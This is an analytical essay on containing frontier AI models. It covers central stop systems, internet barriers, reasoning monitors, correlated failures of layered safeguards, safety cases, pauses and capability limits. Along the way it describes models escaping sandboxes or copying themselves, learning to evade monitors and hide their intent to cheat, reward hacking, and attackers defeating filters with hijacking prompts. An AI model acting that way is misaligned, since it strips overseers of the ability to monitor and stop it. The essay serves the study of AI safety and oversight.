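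Control Room, a system introduced in November, cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that before a model produces anything, the software running it must confirm with a central service that the job still has permission. The system therefore works even if a researcher's own program has no working stop button, and the models also stop if the central service breaks down.

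These measures do not depend equally on the path of capability growth.

| Measure | If growth is gradual | If growth is abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Training without live internet | Blocks most ways out, and staff can repair the gaps that each model reveals | Blocks the known ways out, but a much better hacker may find others |
| Central stop | Works once somebody notices a problem | Works in the same way, unless the model has already copied itself elsewhere |
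| Monitors that read a model's reasoning | Catch most of the bad behaviour that earlier models showed | May miss behaviour that nobody has seen before |
| Alignment training | Improves as staff learn from each model's faults | Rests on tests that staff designed for weaker models |

The central stop holds up best whether capability growth is gradual or abrupt. It adds little burden when unused, and cutting off a strong model is no harder than cutting off a weak one. But it only shortens the last step, shutting the model off. The September monitors took up to 15 minutes to notice the problem, and a more capable model could do more damage in that time.

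The internet barriers are harder to judge. OpenAI tests them continually by having groups of its strongest models try to escape. If growth is gradual, the next model will be only slightly better at escaping than those testers, but after an abrupt jump in capability, the tests would provide little evidence about whether the barriers could hold the new model.

Much of the containment disappears at the second stage. Employees use the model for real work, so it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a big change in risk. The remaining protections depend heavily on the model behaving well and reasoning in a way that monitors can follow. OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor if it writes out its intention to cheat. If a new model stopped writing out such intentions, its alignment tests and monitors could become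 less reliable at the same time.

These safeguards take computing power and time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the computing overhead during development at 20%. If computation were the only input, that overhead would set a developer back by about a quarter of a doubling, which is roughly seven weeks if inputs double every six months, or eight days if they double every month. This delay happens once and does not permanently slow growth. OpenAI has also delayed releasing models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when they needed more time to meet its safety standards.

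### When layers fail together

The case for layering safeguards comes from multiplying their failure rates. If three layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose each layer still fails 10% of the time, but half of those failures come from one shared cause that disables all three. All three layers then fail together about 5% of the time, 50 times as often as if their failures were independent. This is a common-cause failure, like the tsunami that flooded most of Fukushima's backup generators.

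| Number of layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if half of each layer's failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.001% |

When layers share a cause of failure, adding a third or fourth gives almost no extra protection. Making every layer twice as reliable would reduce the chance of all of them failing at once to about 2.5%, if half the failures still had the same cause. Reducing the shared portion of failures from a half to a tenth would reduce that chance to about 1.1%, even if each layer still failed 10% of the time.

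A large jump in capability could cause several safeguards to fail at once. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi accepts that AI progress may look continuous from outside, but argues that important changes can still occur between one model and the next. Existing precautions may then stop working or no longer match the new threats.

A jump can do this without disabling any layer for certain. Suppose each of the three layers fails 5% of the time if growth is gradual and 50% of the time if it is abrupt, and abrupt growth has a 10% chance. On each path, the layers fail independently. The chance that all three fail is:

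0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.5³ = about 1.3%

Nearly all of that comes from the abrupt path. A developer that had measured its layers accurately, but only during gradual growth, would expect them all to fail at once 0.0125% of the time, which is about a hundred times too low.

Attackers can also make layers fail together. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), a summary of findings from the International AI Safety Report, says that layered protections failed in some tests when attackers wrote prompts aimed at each filter in turn. In tests of hidden instructions meant to hijack a model, attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time. Developers have since strengthened their filters, but attackers can still study several filters as easily as one.

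Training can also link the layers. Christiano warned in his lectures that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If a developer trains a model on what its monitors catch, the model may learn to evade the monitors instead of behaving well. Training would then weaken the monitoring layer while making the alignment layer look better.

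A developer can make its layers of safeguards more independent by choosing some that fail for different reasons. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has to interpret it correctly, while a fixed limit on how much data can leave the building doesn't depend on that reasoning. A model that learned to disguise its plans would defeat the monitor but would still have to get past the limit. The limit can also fail, because a small amount of data can do great harm and somebody may set the limit wrongly.

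Using different people can help in the same way. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations deep access to its models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect this. Outsiders may question assumptions that everyone at the company shares. But they still depend on OpenAI for access and records, so their errors won't be fully independent of the company's.

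### Making the case before proceeding

A developer can also require a safety case before taking the next step. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity's risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier model's reinforcement learning run, in which the model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI now requires every research job that uses AI agents to be linked to an approved safety case.

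A case for one training run might claim that the run won't cause serious harm outside the company. The argument could have four parts:

1. The model is very unlikely to reach the internet.
2. If it does, monitors will notice within 15 minutes.
3. Staff can then stop its output within 35 seconds.
4. It couldn't do serious damage in that time.

The first three parts of the argument are partly about the company's own equipment, which engineers can test. The fourth is about the model, and staff have to infer whether it is true from tests of earlier versions. On a gradual path, that evidence is usually good enough. After a leap, the first and fourth parts could both be wrong, and the rest of the argument wouldn't make up for those errors.

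Even so, writing the argument down helps, because a reviewer can ask how much the model would have to improve before the fourth part failed, and approve the run only up to that point. If the model improved beyond it, training would stop until somebody wrote a new safety case. This limit would make the safety case an adaptive safeguard. Without it, staff could keep relying on a convincing safety case written for an earlier, less capable version of the model.

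OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. An aircraft maker can test a finished design before building many copies of it, whereas an AI model keeps changing during training that is meant to make it more capable. For now, a safety case is mainly useful for exposing weak reasoning, and it can't make up for missing evidence.

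### Making the steps smaller

The measures so far take the path of capability growth as given, but developers could also try to slow that growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

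On 30 November, Amodei went further, saying that Anthropic would put off pre-training (the first and largest phase of training) for its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January. Business Standard reports that the company wanted the time to improve the model's security and alignment, and that Amodei denied that a security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the 14-day wait could grow over time.

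A fixed waiting period is useful to a developer that doesn't know whether capability growth will be gradual or abrupt, because it matters little while progress is slow and much more when progress is fast. In the extreme case, all work on the next generation of models stops during the wait.

| Time to produce a new generation with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days | 255 days |
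| 60 days | 74 days | 135 days |
| 20 days | 34 days | 95 days |

A 14-day wait lengthens a 180-day cycle by 8% and a 20-day cycle by 70%. Even if AI did all the other work instantly, the wait would limit a developer to 26 generations a year. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model, which would limit the developer to four to six generations a year.

The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep using older models during the wait and could make each generation a bigger improvement. The wait also begins after training, when a model that has leapt ahead already exists. The rule prevents the developer from using that model to create another leap until someone has examined it, which is valuable on an abrupt path, but it doesn't contain the model itself.

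Fourteen days is also a short time for an examination. OpenAI's follow-up work on Astra took 25 days, so under a 14-day rule the company could have started using the model to build a successor before finishing that work. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have been long enough.

A company that pauses on its own can't keep the whole field on a gradual path, because it delays the most advanced AI by no more than its lead over its nearest rival. Suppose Anthropic is four weeks ahead and stops for six. The rival reaches the same point after four weeks, so the most advanced AI arrives only four weeks later than it would have, and Anthropic is now behind. A company with no lead delays only its own work. It may still make its own models safer, which matters if each company's failure is a separate danger.

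Amodei therefore wants a law under which public agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models and could block their training or release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. It would cover domestic rivals but not foreign ones. The European Union's AI Act and newer laws in California and New York require various tests, published safety plans and incident reports, but Business Standard points out that none of them limits how quickly models can improve themselves. Inspectors would also need a way to tell which research used the new model, and much of that evidence would be inside the company's own systems.

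### How far beyond people?

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published on the same day, proposes a limit on how far superintelligent systems can surpass people instead of a waiting period. They argue that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence could escape human control if it were too far beyond human understanding. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. They say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control.

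A limit of this kind could work on both paths if the developer could measure how far its model is from the next threshold. OpenAI proposed using perplexity combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. If a model gives the next three words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model is then about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

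Staff could measure perplexity throughout training instead of waiting for a finished model. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that it is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It also would not have captured the difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, which came from software around the model. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while users gained abilities well beyond what the limit was meant to allow.

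Diario TI notes that the essay also doesn't say what the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. He expected near-term progress to be limited by the ability to monitor and align models. Monitoring would then be the first practical test, and staff would stop if they could no longer follow what a model was doing, regardless of its perplexity.

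OpenAI and Anthropic agree that competition from rivals is a problem. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It wants the companies to agree on common rules, while Amodei would leave the decision to the law. The companies could reach an agreement sooner than a law could pass, but each would have a reason to break it. They also couldn't easily check whether the others were complying, since even OpenAI's perplexity figures come from private code that outsiders can't check.

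### Slowing down while the brakes are built

Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop when it matters most. He calls the available fixes for misbehaving models "promising but partial". He also thinks the Hugging Face incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the models did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control.

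The argument depends on whether an effective way to stop AI development is ready by the time dangerous AI arrives. Suppose this system of inspectors, agreements and secure computers takes 24 months to build. At full speed, dangerous AI would arrive in 18 months, six months before anyone could stop development. If developers worked at 75% of full speed, it would arrive in 24 months, when the system would be ready.

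Slowing down matters most when the danger would arrive close to the date the safeguards are ready. If the danger were 30 months away at full speed, the safeguards would be ready anyway, and a slowdown would delay progress without improving safety. If it were six months away, developers would have to slow to 25% of full speed for the safeguards to be ready in time. Nobody knows which case is real, so a modest slowdown is a hedge, and it works only if people use the extra time to build the safeguards.

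A slowdown, like any pause, can also backfire if unused computing power accumulates. If developers slow down but governments do nothing, the danger arrives later but governments are no better prepared for it. Christiano's argument supports a slowdown tied to particular projects, such as a working inspection system, much more strongly than it supports delay alone.

How urgent this seems depends on how likely one thinks an AI takeover is. Christiano says that if companies developed AI in the fastest and easiest way, the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. He hopes the real figure is much lower but thinks the risk would still be exceptionally high with realistic policies. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety practices, so he probably knows more about those practices than most critics, though he spoke only for himself.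 His estimate is still a personal judgement, and someone who put the risk at 1% could accept his argument about brakes but be willing to sacrifice much less for them.

### Is any safeguard strong enough?

The case for all these safeguards assumes that at least some would work after an abrupt jump in capability. In its essay, MIRI says that a sufficiently capable superintelligence could probably get around nearly any human security measure. It quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman listed measures such as keeping AI on computers with no outside connection and having outsiders review its code. He was not optimistic that they would work for anything except accidental errors, because people would always be the weak link. In 2023, OpenAI said its alignment techniques at the time would not scale to superintelligence.

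This may well be true of a large enough jump, but some safeguards are still useful. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the next jump exceeds three points on the invented scale, and a 10% chance that it exceeds six. Strengthening containment to handle six points instead of three reduces the chance of failure from 40% to 10%, though neither version could handle a jump of ten. Preventing accidental errors also helps a lot. The September escape began with a configuration error, and monitors caught it.

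But if a ten-point jump would cause a permanent catastrophe, even a small chance of that jump could outweigh the benefits of the stronger containment. A developer that takes such a jump seriously needs a measure that works before the model exists. It could train in smaller steps and examine the model after each, or decide not to train the model at all. Not training is the only safeguard in this section whose success doesn't depend on the size of the jump, but it fails if a rival trains the model instead.

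### Would it be better to fail early?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safeguards could make matters worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't stop her from falling, but it will help her climb higher first, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones.

Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

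1. A safety failure is certain to occur at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safeguards increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, developers shouldn't add safeguards. Most people will reject that conclusion, so Cappelen and colleagues present the seemingly sound argument as a puzzle and challenge the reader to say which premise is wrong.

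Suppose the harm from a failure doubles with each point of capability, and that AI fails at four points without safeguards and at seven with them. The later failure is eight times as harmful. Now suppose the safeguards also give people some chance of avoiding failure altogether, perhaps because they use the extra time to find a lasting solution. That chance must exceed 87.5% before the safeguards reduce the expected harm, so it isn't enough to show that failure is no longer certain. If harm grew by only 20% a point, the chance would have to exceed about 42%.

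Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards will improve faster than the danger grows, for three reasons. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Causing damage doesn't take the fine control that near-perfect safety requires. And even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the balance will fluctuate, and one bad period could be disastrous.

Layers seem to answer the second point best when they fail independently. In the example, each independent layer cuts the chance of failure tenfold, even though it is far from perfect. A shared cause of failure removes most of that advantage. If half of the failures are in common, adding layers can't bring the chance of failure below 5%, and the developer has to address the shared cause to reduce it further.

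The third premise is easier to resist because it depends on how the developer uses its safeguards. Chalk helps a climber go higher, whereas a waiting period or capability limit slows a developer down, so the argument doesn't count against either. It does count against a company that treats each new safeguard as permission to build a more powerful model. This is a real risk at OpenAI, which uses safety reviews to decide whether a model can move to the next stage. The company could reduce the risk by agreeing, before it builds a new safeguard, how capable a model that safeguard will allow.

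The plan to let AI fail early also relies on gradual growth, because it assumes that an unprotected system will fail while it is still weak. Suppose capability instead jumps from three points to nine. The system fails whether its safeguards can cope with four points or seven, so withholding the stronger safeguards gains nothing. Safeguards that could cope with ten points would have prevented the failure.

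Another approach is to reduce the harm a failure causes. Resilience measures such as hospital backups do this, but no such measures exist for the worst cases.

People can also learn from failures much smaller than those Cappelen and colleagues consider, which are events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The Hugging Face incident was far below that threshold, but OpenAI rebuilt its research systems because of it. A developer with several layers of safeguards can study every case in which one layer failed and another prevented the harm, if someone records those cases and has the authority to stop work because of them.
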